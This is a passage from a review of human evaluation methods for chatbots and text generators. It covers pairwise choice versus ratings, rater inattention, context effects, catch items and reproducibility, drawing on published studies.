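The training pair, BlenderBot and its Reddit version, is the most relevant to contextual fit. BlenderBot won 85% to 93% of comparisons when raters chose between replies at each turn, but only 54% to 70% when they compared whole conversations between a person and each model. Smith and colleagues suggest that someone in the middle of a conversation easily notices a reply that ignores their last message, especially next to one that doesn't. The raters' written reasons support this. Those who picked BlenderBot often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges", while those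 who picked the Reddit version tended to mention a topic, such as a robot or Paris. The evidence is still indirect, because raters were not asked whether a reply made sense.

Part of the advantage of choosing at every turn also comes from the winner-takes-all rule and from leaving out the first turn. With a plain average over all turns, BlenderBot's win rate was 80% for preference, 81% for humanness and 71% for interest. The Likert ratings gave 71%, 73% and 70%, so the advantage remains for preference and humanness but is much smaller than it first appears.

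Whether people take part in the conversation may affect the results as much as whether they rate or choose. People who choose replies or give a final rating have talked to the chatbot themselves, while people who compare finished conversations read someone else's. For the training pair, the final ratings favoured BlenderBot more than the whole-conversation choices did, although each person who gave a final rating saw only one chatbot.

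For the length pair, every form of pairwise choice gave BlenderBot a larger lead than separate ratings did. For the size pair, the Likert rating at the end of the conversation gave the largest lead. But with about 68 ratings per chatbot, those win rates have a standard error of around five percentage points, so the Likert rating's advantage over choices between whole conversations could be due to chance.

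Per-turn choices also show where in a conversation a chatbot wins. BlenderBot won 26% to 31% of first turns against the smaller version, probably because the smaller one opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much more often. A greeting is little evidence of how well a chatbot follows a conversation, which is a good reason to report first turns separately.

The final rating doesn't reflect all turns equally either. Smith and colleagues used the yes/no labels on each reply to predict the same person's Likert rating, and labels on later replies generally predicted it better. They call this a possible *recency effect*, in which people give most weight to what they read last. Alternatively, raters may have formed an opinion of the chatbot by the last few turns, which then influenced both the labels and the final rating.

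#### Hours of work

Comparing two chatbots turn by turn took an average of 5.7 hours of work per question, and comparing their whole conversations took 6.0. Rating one chatbot took 4.4 hours, but this covered all three questions with both kinds of rating. Comparing two chatbots on three questions therefore took about 17 hours with per-turn choices and 9 with ratings. Comparing all six pairs of the four chatbots would take about 103 hours with per-turn choices and 18 with ratings.

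The methods don't give equal precision for the same number of hours. When Smith and colleagues estimated the time each method needed to reach a significant result, the best method again depended on the pair of chatbots, roughly as in the table of win rates. Ratings also varied strongly with the day of collection, perhaps because different crowd workers were available, so researchers can't safely compare today's ratings of a new chatbot with last month's ratings of an old one. Smith and colleagues therefore had raters score all four chatbots at the same time.

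### Does a larger lead mean a better method?

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be the better chatbot in every pair, so they treat a higher win rate for BlenderBot as a sign that an evaluation method is more sensitive. This inference is weak, particularly for the length pair. As they note, raters may simply like long replies, and seeing a long and a short one together would make that preference easier to act on.

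Raters who gave yes/no labels to one reply at a time found 70% of BlenderBot's replies engaging, compared with 71% of replies generated without a minimum length. Raters who saw both replies together preferred BlenderBot's 63% of the time, often because it was "detailed" or "longer". Either the yes/no labels failed to detect a real improvement, or the pairwise choices exaggerated a superficial one. The extra length probably brought some benefit, since raters who saw only one chatbot also found BlenderBot's replies interesting more often (44% of the time, compared with 35%).

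A taste for length can hide a difference in contextual fit. Suppose 95% of chatbot A's replies make sense and only 90% of B's do, but B's replies are longer. Raters pick the sensible reply whenever only one makes sense, and otherwise pick the longer reply 70% of the time. If failures are independent, B wins

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.70 ≈ 65%

of comparisons, although it produces nonsense twice as often. The first term covers contexts where only B makes sense, and 0.86 is the share where both replies make sense or neither does.

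The two models in the size pair may not differ in quality. An earlier comparison of self-chats found no significant difference between them. If they are about equally good, a win rate near 50% is correct and a method that gives 66% is misleading.

A better test would use chatbots with a known difference. Researchers could replace every fifth reply of a chatbot with one from an unrelated conversation, and measure how many hours each method takes to identify the damaged version. They could also pad replies with empty phrases and check that the padding doesn't improve a chatbot's results under either method.

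### Rating replies or comparing conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 100 conversations between students and each of four chatbots, with about 15 chatbot replies per conversation. Experienced annotators judged the conversations in four ways. They rated every reply from 1 to 5, rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5, chose between two conversations, and gave each reply yes/no labels for particular behaviours. Finch and colleagues call the last method ABC-Eval. One of its labels, "irrelevant", is for a reply that interrupts the topic with unrelated information.

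The four chatbots form six pairs, and the table shows how many pairs each method separated at the 5% level. The first three methods covered the same eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and grammar, so each method had 48 tests. The times are for judging all the qualities or, for ABC-Eval, the final set of labels.

| Method | Relevance: pairs separated | All eight qualities: tests significant | Minutes per conversation |
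|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of every reply | 3 of 6 | 26 of 48 | 19.9 |
| Rating of the conversation | 2 of 6 | 18 of 48 | 2.8 |
| Choice between conversations | 0 of 6 | 6 of 48 | 4.4 |
| Yes/no label "irrelevant" | 2 of 6 | not applicable | 15.2 |

Asking annotators to choose between conversations revealed very little difference between the chatbots, since two or three of the 48 tests would be significant by chance even if the chatbots were identical. Annotators agreed more on most of the yes/no labels than on ratings or choices.

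Finch and colleagues tested only choices between whole conversations, which may be why their results seem to contradict those of Smith and colleagues, whose largest win rates came from pairwise choice. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, choices between single replies gave the largest lead when one chatbot's replies made less sense, and choices between whole conversations gave a much smaller lead on the training pair. Testing choices between single replies would have required two replies to exactly the same context, but Finch and colleagues' students had held a separate conversation with each chatbot.

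The sample was also small. Each pair of chatbots had only 32 choices between conversations, so Finch and colleagues cut the data for the other methods to 32 conversations per chatbot. With 32 choices, a test has 80% power only if the better chatbot wins about 74% of the time, and power is lower if some raters answer "neither". Thirty-two conversations contain about 480 replies to label. A test of proportions on the yes/no labels treats those replies as independent, which they are not, so it probably overstates how well the labels separated the chatbots.

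The two methods also take different amounts of work for the same number of conversations. An annotator could make four or five choices between conversations in the time needed to rate every reply in one conversation on all eight qualities. With about 145 choices instead of 32, the smallest detectable win rate would fall from 74% to about 62%, provided there were enough conversations to compare.

Rating every reply for contextual fit alone may take less time than choosing between conversations. Annotators rated the eight qualities in separate tasks, so if each task took equally long, rating relevance would take about 2.5 minutes per conversation, compared with 4.4 minutes for a choice between conversations. The ratings also show which replies failed.

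### Seeing two outputs and having to choose

Switching from a rating scale to pairwise choice changes several things at once, since the rater sees two outputs together, has fewer possible answers and can't give both outputs a high score. Marty, Chemla and Sprouse (2020), in *The effect of three basic task features on the sensitivity of acceptability*, distinguish similar features in ten experiments on how natural a sentence sounds. They vary whether the sentences appear alone or together, how many answers are available and whether the answers have labels.

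Linguists call such judgements *acceptability judgements* and often collect them on pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. For example, "What did Tom say that Ann bought?" sounds natural, while "What did Tom laugh because Ann bought?" does not. An experiment can miss a real difference if its format is too insensitive or it has too few participants. *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments* (Sprouse and Almeida, 2017) examines this risk for four formats, 50 sizes of difference and groups of 5 to 100 people.

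Hartman, Gibson and their co-authors repeated a 2013 study by Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida with 100 contrasts sampled from a linguistics journal. They tested the contrasts both by having people choose between the two sentences and by having people rate them. As in the 2013 study, the differences ranged from very large to small or non-existent, so a result of no difference in either format may sometimes be correct.

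Published contrasts still test a format better than the win rates for BlenderBot do, because linguists have stated the expected answer beforehand. However, the two sentences in a contrast are nearly the same, so a rater's preference for a length or topic can hardly affect the choice, whereas two chatbot replies may differ in every respect. The sentences also had no conversation before them, so the task is closer to judging fluency than contextual fit.

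Translation researchers have tested whether the benefit of pairwise choice comes from seeing two outputs or from having to choose between them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three professional translators judged each passage in three formats. The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which of two translations was better or whether they tied.

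| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| See one translation, mark its errors | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| See two translations, mark the errors in each | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| See two translations, choose the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing between two translations raised agreement only slightly. Marking errors with both translations in view helped more, at least for German. One reason is that translators marked errors shared by both translations more consistently. For Chinese to English, this consistency rose from 27% to 67.5% when both translations were on the screen. When someone marks a shared error in only one translation, two equally good translations get different scores.

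The translators had judged single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024, so the format may not explain the whole improvement. Consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points for systems that never appeared side by side. Song and colleagues think that comparing translations may have sharpened the translators' standards, but the translators may also have become more careful for some other reason. The ranking of the systems hardly changed between formats. Choosing between two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in single ones, so it is probably the better option when only the ranking matters.

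In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators saw between one and four Japanese translations of the same English source, marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100, without having to choose between them. Disagreement in the table is the average difference between two translators' scores for the same translation.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Disagreement | Errors marked per passage |
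|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Translators worked 31% faster and disagreed less when they had three translations on the screen, but they also marked fewer errors. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, so they may have been faster partly because they worked less thoroughly. Their agreement with their own earlier scores did not clearly improve.

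Clearer instructions helped about as much as showing more translations. In a smaller experiment, Zouhar and colleagues kept one translation on the screen but added a tutorial, described what the scores meant and limited scores to steps of five points. Disagreement fell from 15.9 to 13.4. Many comparisons of formats also change the instructions, so the instructions could easily account for a difference between formats.

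Even when raters score each output separately, their scores depend on what else is on the screen. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger translation nearby slightly lowered a translation's score, but every system's average was higher with two or more translations on the screen than with one. The weakest system averaged 58.0 when its translations appeared alone and 68.7 when they appeared in pairs. Such scores can rank systems that raters saw in the same layout, but they aren't comparable across layouts.

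Showing evaluators a second output does not always make their ratings more consistent. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation (2025)*, evaluators who saw the source text rated translations one at a time or in pairs. When they rated pairs, their scores were more consistent for one of the two systems but varied more widely for the other.

The experiments described so far used human raters, but *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports a similar test with language models as judges of translations. The models ranked translations more reliably for accuracy and fluency when shown two at once, but they did not get better at locating errors. When judging pairs, Gemini 3 Flash marked fewer false errors and missed more real ones. The human translators in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations. However, a model's improvement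 in ranking is not evidence that people would improve by the same amount.

### The same experts rate and compare

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used the same raters and items for both rating and pairwise choice. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings of three types, with five experts and 50 paintings for each type. The experts first rated five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of paintings of each type on the same qualities.

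The experts used the same scale differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for each score and could look at them again at any time. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s in their ratings ranged from 10% to 81%.

The experts' rankings were more similar when based on choices than on ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the items identically and 0 when their rankings do not agree at all, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. But this result favours choices, because each expert compared each painting about 24 times per quality and rated it only once.

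A fairer comparison is between the experts' real choices in the 612 pairs and the choices implied by each expert's scores for the same paintings. Fleiss' kappa was 0.306 for the implied choices and 0.373 for the real ones. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of the implied choices and 42.4% of the real ones. Pairwise choice therefore keeps some advantage, though two paintings often get the same score on a five-point scale even if the expert slightly prefers one. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, because they always rated them first.

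The extra agreement from pairwise choice took about 108 hours of work in total, or seven hours per expert, compared with about 7 hours for ratings, or half an hour per expert. One expert's choices produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' choices. The average of three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, correlated at 0.910 with the average of all five experts' ratings. The second correlation is inflated because three experts make up most of a panel of five. Even so, adding raters may well be a better use of time than having one rater make hundreds of comparisons.

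Zhao and colleagues tested whether fewer pairs would have been enough, using choices by a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A ranking from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with one from all 1,225 possible pairs, and the correlation had levelled off well before 612. The test used only the model's choices, so experts might need more or fewer comparisons.

A person can also choose one answer but rate another higher. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares experts' overall preferences between long answers with the scores the same experts gave those answers on separate criteria. Some experts' preferences matched their own scores much better than others' did. An overall preference can depend on qualities that the criteria leave out, or on how much weight an expert gives each criterion. Researchers studying contextual fit therefore have to ask about it directly, whether they use ratings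 or pairwise choice.

As in the image caption experiment, agreement depended on what the experts compared. It was substantially higher for three clearly different systems than for all six, several of which were similar.

Pairwise choices alone still can't show whether the winner is good. Zhao and colleagues solve this by using paintings whose expert ratings closely agree as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale, and placing the others between them according to the choices. This could also work for chatbots. Raters would score a small set of replies for contextual fit, and researchers would include the replies with the most consistent scores in the pairwise comparisons. If a chatbot regularly lost to a reply that raters had agreed barely made sense, its wins against other chatbots would be little evidence that its own replies fit their context.

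## Surveys and repeat studies of who rates and what they read

Raters who skip the context can't judge whether an output fits it. In *STORIUM*, Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe an evaluation in which most crowd workers skipped the context. STORIUM is a website where people take turns writing long stories together. The researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to suggest the next entry, and the site's writers could ask for a suggestion, edit it and rate it from 1 to 5.

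### Raters who had not read the story

Akoury and colleagues also paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 100 suggestions from each of two versions of the system. Stories on the site average more than 19,000 tokens, so the workers saw only the text the model had received, at most about 1,000 tokens. Three workers rated each suggestion. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.07 and 0.20 on every question, including fluency.

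The median time between submissions showed that most Mechanical Turk workers had not read the context. The platform still reported an ample average of ten minutes per task because workers often accepted several tasks at once, waited a few minutes and then submitted the answers in quick succession.

In a second run, workers saw only the suggestion and no longer answered the question about relevance. The table shows average ratings for the better version of the system, with kappa in brackets.

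| Question | Crowd, with context | Crowd, without context | STORIUM writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.59 (0.17) | 4.01 (0.46) | 3.96 |
| Coherence | 3.50 (0.10) | 3.63 (0.27) | 3.41 |
| Relevance | 3.32 (0.09) | not asked | 2.55 |

Workers agreed much better on fluency when the context was removed, even though judging fluency doesn't require context. The long context had apparently made them careless about the whole task, not only about relevance. Studies of contextual fit can't remove the context, though, because workers need it to judge fit.

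Crowd workers gave the suggestions an average of 3.32 for relevance, while the writers, who knew their own stories, gave 2.55. The averages aren't strictly comparable because the writers were rating suggestions they had asked for themselves, but workers who haven't read a story can't notice that a suggestion doesn't belong in it. The writers' edits support the lower score. They kept only about 16% of the suggested text, and the share they kept correlated more strongly with their ratings for relevance (0.51) than for fluency (0.13).

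### Crowd workers and English teachers

Readers of a paper usually can't tell whether its raters had the same problem. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to judge stories, puns and similar texts. Of these, 35 did not report workers' pay, 32 did not report the qualifications required, and 14 did not report how many people rated each item. Small panels are also common. Gehrmann and colleagues cite another survey in which 39% of papers used between one and five evaluators.

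Karpinska and colleagues then ran their own study using the most popular design. They took 200 short writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a person and one by GPT-2, and cut the stories to 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. All the workers in the table came from English-speaking countries and had good records on the platform. Three English teachers did the same task.

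| Raters | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time, day 1 | 3.71 | 3.44 | 0.27 |
| Crowd, one story at a time, day 2 | 3.71 | 3.44 | 0.27 |
| Crowd, one story at a time, day 3 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 0.02 |
| Crowd, both stories together | 3.49 | 2.70 | 0.79 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 | 1.28 |

The first three rows compare three runs on the human stories with a single run on the GPT-2 stories. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt almost immediately, and the teachers found this lack of relevance easier to judge than its other faults. Yet a researcher using the third day's figures would conclude that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did.

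When raters saw both stories together, the gap between the scores was three times as large as on the first two days, mostly because the scores for GPT-2 fell. Workers who see only weak stories probably come to accept them as normal. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two.

The teachers' advantage may therefore come partly from the design. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories, starting with the human ones, so they had one standard for both kinds, while different groups of crowd workers rated each kind. It is fairer to compare the teachers with the workers who saw both stories. The teachers' gap was still larger, at 1.28 against 0.79.

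#### Why the same task gave different results

The three runs on human-written stories used the same stories, settings and time of day, but different workers. Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13. A few workers can supply more than half of the ratings in a run, so the average depends heavily on which workers take part. If one person supplies a fifth of the ratings and scores everything a point too low, the average falls by 0.2, nearly as much as relevance fell on the third day.

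Many workers also rated too fast. The platform reported an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. When Karpinska and colleagues excluded everyone with a median under 40 seconds, they removed an average of 42% of the ratings. On the second day, this raised average coherence from 3.92 to 4.33 but average relevance only from 3.71 to 3.74. The fast workers' average relevance rating happened to be close to the slower workers' average, so a plausible average is not evidence that raters read the text.

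A high approval rate on the platform is a weak safeguard, because employers rarely reject work and an estimated 95% of workers have a rate of at least 98%. Ratings of 200 stories cost $144 from crowd workers and $187.50 from the teachers, but 42% of the crowd's ratings were discarded. Replacing them at the same rate would raise the cost of the crowd's ratings to about $250.

Teachers make mistakes as well. Two of them met to discuss the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. Before the discussion, they rated these again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories. Some disagreements arose because one teacher lacked general knowledge that the story relied on, and most of those that remained arose because one teacher was stricter than the other. All the teachers found coherence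 hardest to judge in GPT-2's stories, because they kept trying to work out what the author could have meant.

#### Other teachers, and a model as judge

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, repeated the comparison with three other teachers and newly generated GPT-2 stories. These teachers also saw a difference, rating human stories 3.35 for relevance and GPT-2 stories 2.38. But they agreed with each other far less than the 2021 teachers did. Their alpha for relevance was 0.05 on human stories and −0.03 on GPT-2 stories, compared with 0.25 and 0.54 in 2021.

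Chiang and Lee gave the same instructions to several language models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from before ChatGPT, also preferred the human stories, while two weaker models showed no clear preference. On relevance, its ranking of the stories resembled the ranking from the teachers' average scores, with a Kendall's tau of 0.38 for human stories and 0.43 for GPT-2's. (Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.)

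This result is hard to reconcile with an alpha near zero, because an average of three random scores would not correlate with anything. The most likely explanation is that the teachers ranked the stories in a similar order but differed in strictness, which alpha counts as disagreement. Standardising each teacher's scores before calculating alpha would test this.

### Students, annotators and chatbot developers

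Differences between groups of raters also matter for chatbots. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, returned to the 400 conversations with four chatbots that they had used to compare rating methods. Four groups rated the conversations from 1 to 5 and made pairwise choices between them:

- 46 students who had held the conversations themselves
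- 8 students who only read them
- 32 crowd workers from an annotation company
- 3 chatbot developers, who had not worked on any of the four chatbots

On single conversations, the groups agreed little about whether replies were on topic. Alpha between groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.45 for ratings and from 0.11 to 0.40 for choices.

Finch and colleagues then asked whether the groups saw the same differences between chatbots. They divided the gap between two chatbots' average ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings and compared the results across groups. When the developers were excluded, the results rarely differed by more than 0.2 between groups. With about 100 ratings per chatbot in the largest groups, chance alone would produce differences of roughly 0.15, so these groups may have seen nearly the same gaps.

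Finch and colleagues recommend ratings because pairwise choices varied more from group to group. Part of the extra variation could be chance. One chatbot's win is usually another's loss, so a run of lucky wins raises one score and lowers the other, which doubles its effect on the gap between them.

The developers stood out in both formats, with differences above 0.4 on many qualities, because they saw larger gaps between the chatbots than anyone else. Developers may notice faults that other people miss, or these three may have been harsh. In either case, Finch and colleagues sensibly advise against using developers to predict what ordinary users will think.

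Taking part in the conversation can also affect how raters judge it. On consistency (whether a chatbot contradicts itself), the closest match was between the results of crowd workers and those of students who only read the conversations. Finch and colleagues suggest that outsiders judge such questions more objectively. On contextual fit, the person who had the conversation has the advantage of knowing what they meant, while an outsider may accept a reply based on a misunderstanding of the user's question.

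### How context changes a rating

Even attentive raters may judge a text differently once they see its context. In *The Influence of Context on Sentence Acceptability Judgements*, Bernardy, Lappin and Lau (2018) damaged 100 Wikipedia sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back. About 20 crowd workers rated how natural each version sounded on a four-point scale, seeing it either alone or between its neighbouring sentences.

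Context raised the ratings of bad sentences and slightly lowered those of the best. The rating of one garbled version, which began "david field, harry' the son was the president of", rose from 1.63 to 3.00. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's also fell from 0.63 to 0.29, partly because good and bad sentences now had similar scores.

The surrounding text may have raised the ratings of damaged sentences by making them easier to understand, or by leaving people with less attention for the sentence itself. To test this, *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) added a condition in which the context came from an unrelated article. Damaged sentences again scored higher, although the unrelated text could not have explained them. This supports the attention explanation, which *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*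 (2026) repeats. The real context raised ratings slightly more than the unrelated one did, so fit also had some effect.

The evidence that context hurts good sentences is much weaker. Sentences rated at least 3.5 lost only 0.08 points on average. Some of them probably scored that high by luck in the run without context, so their ratings would have fallen slightly in any second run. Bad sentences gained 0.45 points, which is too much to explain this way.

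Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts* that showing people an image before a sentence hardly changed their ratings. This fits the attention explanation, since looking at a picture takes less effort than reading a paragraph.

In the experiment with unrelated contexts, Lau and colleagues asked only how natural the sentence was, not whether it suited the text before it. Ratings after real and unrelated contexts correlated at 0.89, and people who had just read three sentences about something else marked the next sentence down only slightly. Studies of contextual fit therefore have to ask about fit explicitly, because showing people the context doesn't make them judge whether the sentence follows from it.

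#### Faults that only the context reveals

Raters need context to detect faults that lie between sentences. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) re-examined a claim that a system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals do. Earlier raters had scored single sentences. Läubli and colleagues had professional translators choose between the human and the machine translation, both for single sentences and for whole articles of about eight sentences. One group compared the translations with the Chinese original for meaning, while the other saw only the English and chose the better text.

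| Question | Unit | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Meaning | Article | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Better English | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Better English | Article | 99 | 44 | 69% |

When raters compared translations for meaning, they rated the machine's about as high as the professionals' on single sentences but clearly lower on whole articles. An article about a phone app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone reading one sentence at a time has no reason to object to the last two names, but someone reading the whole article may think it is about three different apps.

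The shift from 46% to 58% would be about two and a half standard errors if the choices were independent, but they are not, because several people judged the same articles. The rise from 62% to 69% for the quality of the English could easily be chance. Only two translators' judgements of single sentences counted for each question, so the experiment is too small to measure how much context helps. The app's changing name is still good evidence that raters can miss a fault when they see only single sentences. Raters who see one chatbot reply at a time can likewise miss that the chatbot gives a user's sister a different name in every reply.

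These translators and the raters of Wikipedia sentences responded to context in opposite ways, but they were looking for different faults. Raters can recognise a garbled sentence on its own, so reading its neighbours mainly distracts them, but they need those neighbours to notice an inconsistent name. A study that measures both fluency and contextual fit would probably do best to collect fluency ratings in a separate task, without the context.

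### Getting the same result twice

An evaluation can be repeatable even when individual raters have low agreement. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* by running the same study twice. Each worker chatted with six systems on a topic of their choice. After each chat, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements, including "The chatbot stays on topic."

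One of the six systems was a decoy that gave random replies from other conversations, with some words replaced. Ji and colleagues kept only workers who rated the decoy significantly lower than the other five systems, which about 70% did in the first run and 56% in the second. They also standardised each worker's scores.

The overall scores of the ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 between the two runs. The correlation was 0.951 for staying on topic and 0.899 for consistency, but only 0.646 for how robotic a chatbot seemed. High correlations are easier to reach when some systems are much better than others, as they were here. A stricter test is whether both runs support the same conclusion about each pair of chatbots. At the 5% significance level, they did for 82% of the 45 pairs and led to different conclusions about the other eight or so.

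A minimum time requirement would have missed the workers who failed the decoy check. They took slightly longer per conversation than those who passed, 7.0 minutes against 6.5 in the first run and 7.6 against 6.9 in the second. Everyone had to type at least ten messages, so nobody could rush through as the story raters had. Pairs of workers who failed agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict, while the most common correlation between pairs who passed was between 0.6 and 0.7.

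A filter this strict would also reject a careful person who thought all six systems were terrible, which is a plausible view because several of the ordinary chatbots were weak. The remaining workers are those who see large differences between systems, so their ratings may show larger differences than most people would see.

#### Other laboratories

Repeating someone else's study is harder than repeating one's own. ReproHum, a project with more than 20 partner laboratories, reruns published human evaluations, and researchers also report such attempts in a regular shared task. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes its fifth round. The original papers often leave out details that a second laboratory needs, as one would expect from the survey of 45 papers.

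Two repeats of the same study disagreed on whether its fluency results held up. In the original evaluation, people judged continuations from DExperts, a method for controlling what a language model writes, and from several alternatives. In *ReproHum #0927-3*, raters again found DExperts less toxic and more fluent, but they gave every method higher scores than the original raters had. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, a different laboratory could not reproduce the fluency results. Its participants were more likely than the original raters to prefer one of the responses. The team had little information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual answers.

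Two panels with the same preferences can produce different results if one picks a winner more readily than the other. Suppose both slightly prefer A in most cases. If one panel calls these cases ties and the other picks A, only the second will report a clear win. Instructions about when to use a tie, with a few worked examples, would make such studies easier to repeat. The higher scores for every method are less serious because they don't change how the methods compare.

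### Checks for inattention

A catch item is useful only if careless raters are likely to get it wrong. Anyone who gives everything high scores will pass an item that obviously deserves a high score. Bernardy and colleagues used undamaged sentences as catch items, so they also removed workers whose average rating was 3.5 or more out of 4.

Läubli and colleagues shuffled the words of one translation in some pairs, leaving only the beginning and end intact so that raters could not spot the damage by glancing at the first line. One of their professional translators did poorly on the shuffled articles, and they discarded that person's judgements. But raters can spot shuffled words without looking at the context, so this check tests only whether they have read the output.

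An intact reply from another conversation is a better catch item for contextual fit, because it reads well and is wrong only for this context. The decoy chatbot's replies were similar, but their replaced words meant that even someone who had forgotten the conversation could spot them. A swapped reply can also be too easy to reject, since raters often need only glance at the user's last message. A reply that contradicts a much earlier message, such as one suggesting an almond cake to the user with the nut allergy, is a better test of whether raters have read a long context.

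Researchers can also check whether raters have read the context by asking them about it. Lau and colleagues had people choose the topic of the preceding paragraph from four options before they saw the sentence to be rated. Over three quarters of the workers passed all the checks, which shows that they had taken in the general subject, but not whether they had taken in the details.

One catch question per person is not enough to identify careless raters. *COMPASS* (2022) describes an earlier evaluation of story passages by Ippolito and colleagues, who hid one catch question among eleven. Workers did little better than chance on it. That result is alarming for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show which workers were careless, because half of all guessers pass a single yes/no question. With ten such questions and a pass mark of eight, about 5% of guessers would pass, as would 99% of raters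 who answer each question correctly 95% of the time.

#### Showing a pair again in reverse

With pairwise choice, researchers can show a rater the same two continuations again later, with left and right swapped. A rater who always clicks on the left will now pick the other continuation, while one who guesses will do so half the time. Researchers can easily tell them apart over several repeats, because the first rater's contradictory choices are all on the left and the guesser's are split evenly between left and right.

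Each repeated pair needs one continuation that is clearly better than the other, because even careful raters often contradict themselves when the two are about equally good. The repeats should also be far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answer.

Reversing the order of two responses is an even cleaner test when the question is symmetrical. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate how similar the two chatbot responses were in each of 90 pairs. Swapping the responses cannot change the right answer, so any change in the rating must come from noise or the order.

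In the same study, annotators first rated overall similarity, then rated meaning and form separately in a second round. Form still correlated with the overall rating after Qiu and colleagues controlled for meaning (a partial correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.71 for meaning). A second round with different questions can show what people had in mind when they answered a general question, though it doesn't test attention.

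#### Raters who ask a language model

All these checks assume that the person being paid is the one who answers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use* reports an experiment in which 161 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, summarised scientific abstracts. The researchers used a trained classifier to detect summaries written by language models. Model use fell when workers were asked not to use one or when doing so was made harder, but it remained common.

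Writing a summary takes more effort than clicking on a rating, so workers are probably less tempted to use a language model for most rating tasks. The temptation is likely to be strongest when the context is long, which is also when people are most inclined to skip reading it. Catch items will not expose workers who rely on a current model, because it could easily detect a reply from another conversation or keep track of a nut allergy.

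Measuring agreement won't identify workers who paste tasks into a language model either, and agreement may even improve when they do. When Chiang and Lee sampled three answers from text-davinci-003 for each human-written story, alpha for relevance was 0.71, compared with 0.05 for the three teachers. Workers who paste the same task into the same model could agree as closely as those three answers did. An unusually high alpha from an anonymous crowd on a difficult question is therefore a reason to check how the workers produced their answers, for example by recording when they copy the text or leave the page.

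## Experiments on fluency, confident tone and correctness

A rater can read the whole context, pass every attention check and still approve a false reply, such as the claim that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain. Checking a reply's claims takes knowledge or a search, and many researchers suspect that raters avoid this effort by judging how the reply reads, which is much easier. If so, a model could raise its scores by writing more smoothly or confidently, even if its replies made no more sense.

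Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes something in *processing fluency*, and people seem to treat it as a sign of truth. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) found that people rated statements they had seen before as more likely to be true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people judged more statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", to be true when the colour of the type made them easy to read. A confident tone could make statements seem true for a different reason, since people who sound sure often do know what they are talking about. Most experiments on model outputs concern tone rather than ease of reading.

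### What overall scores leave out

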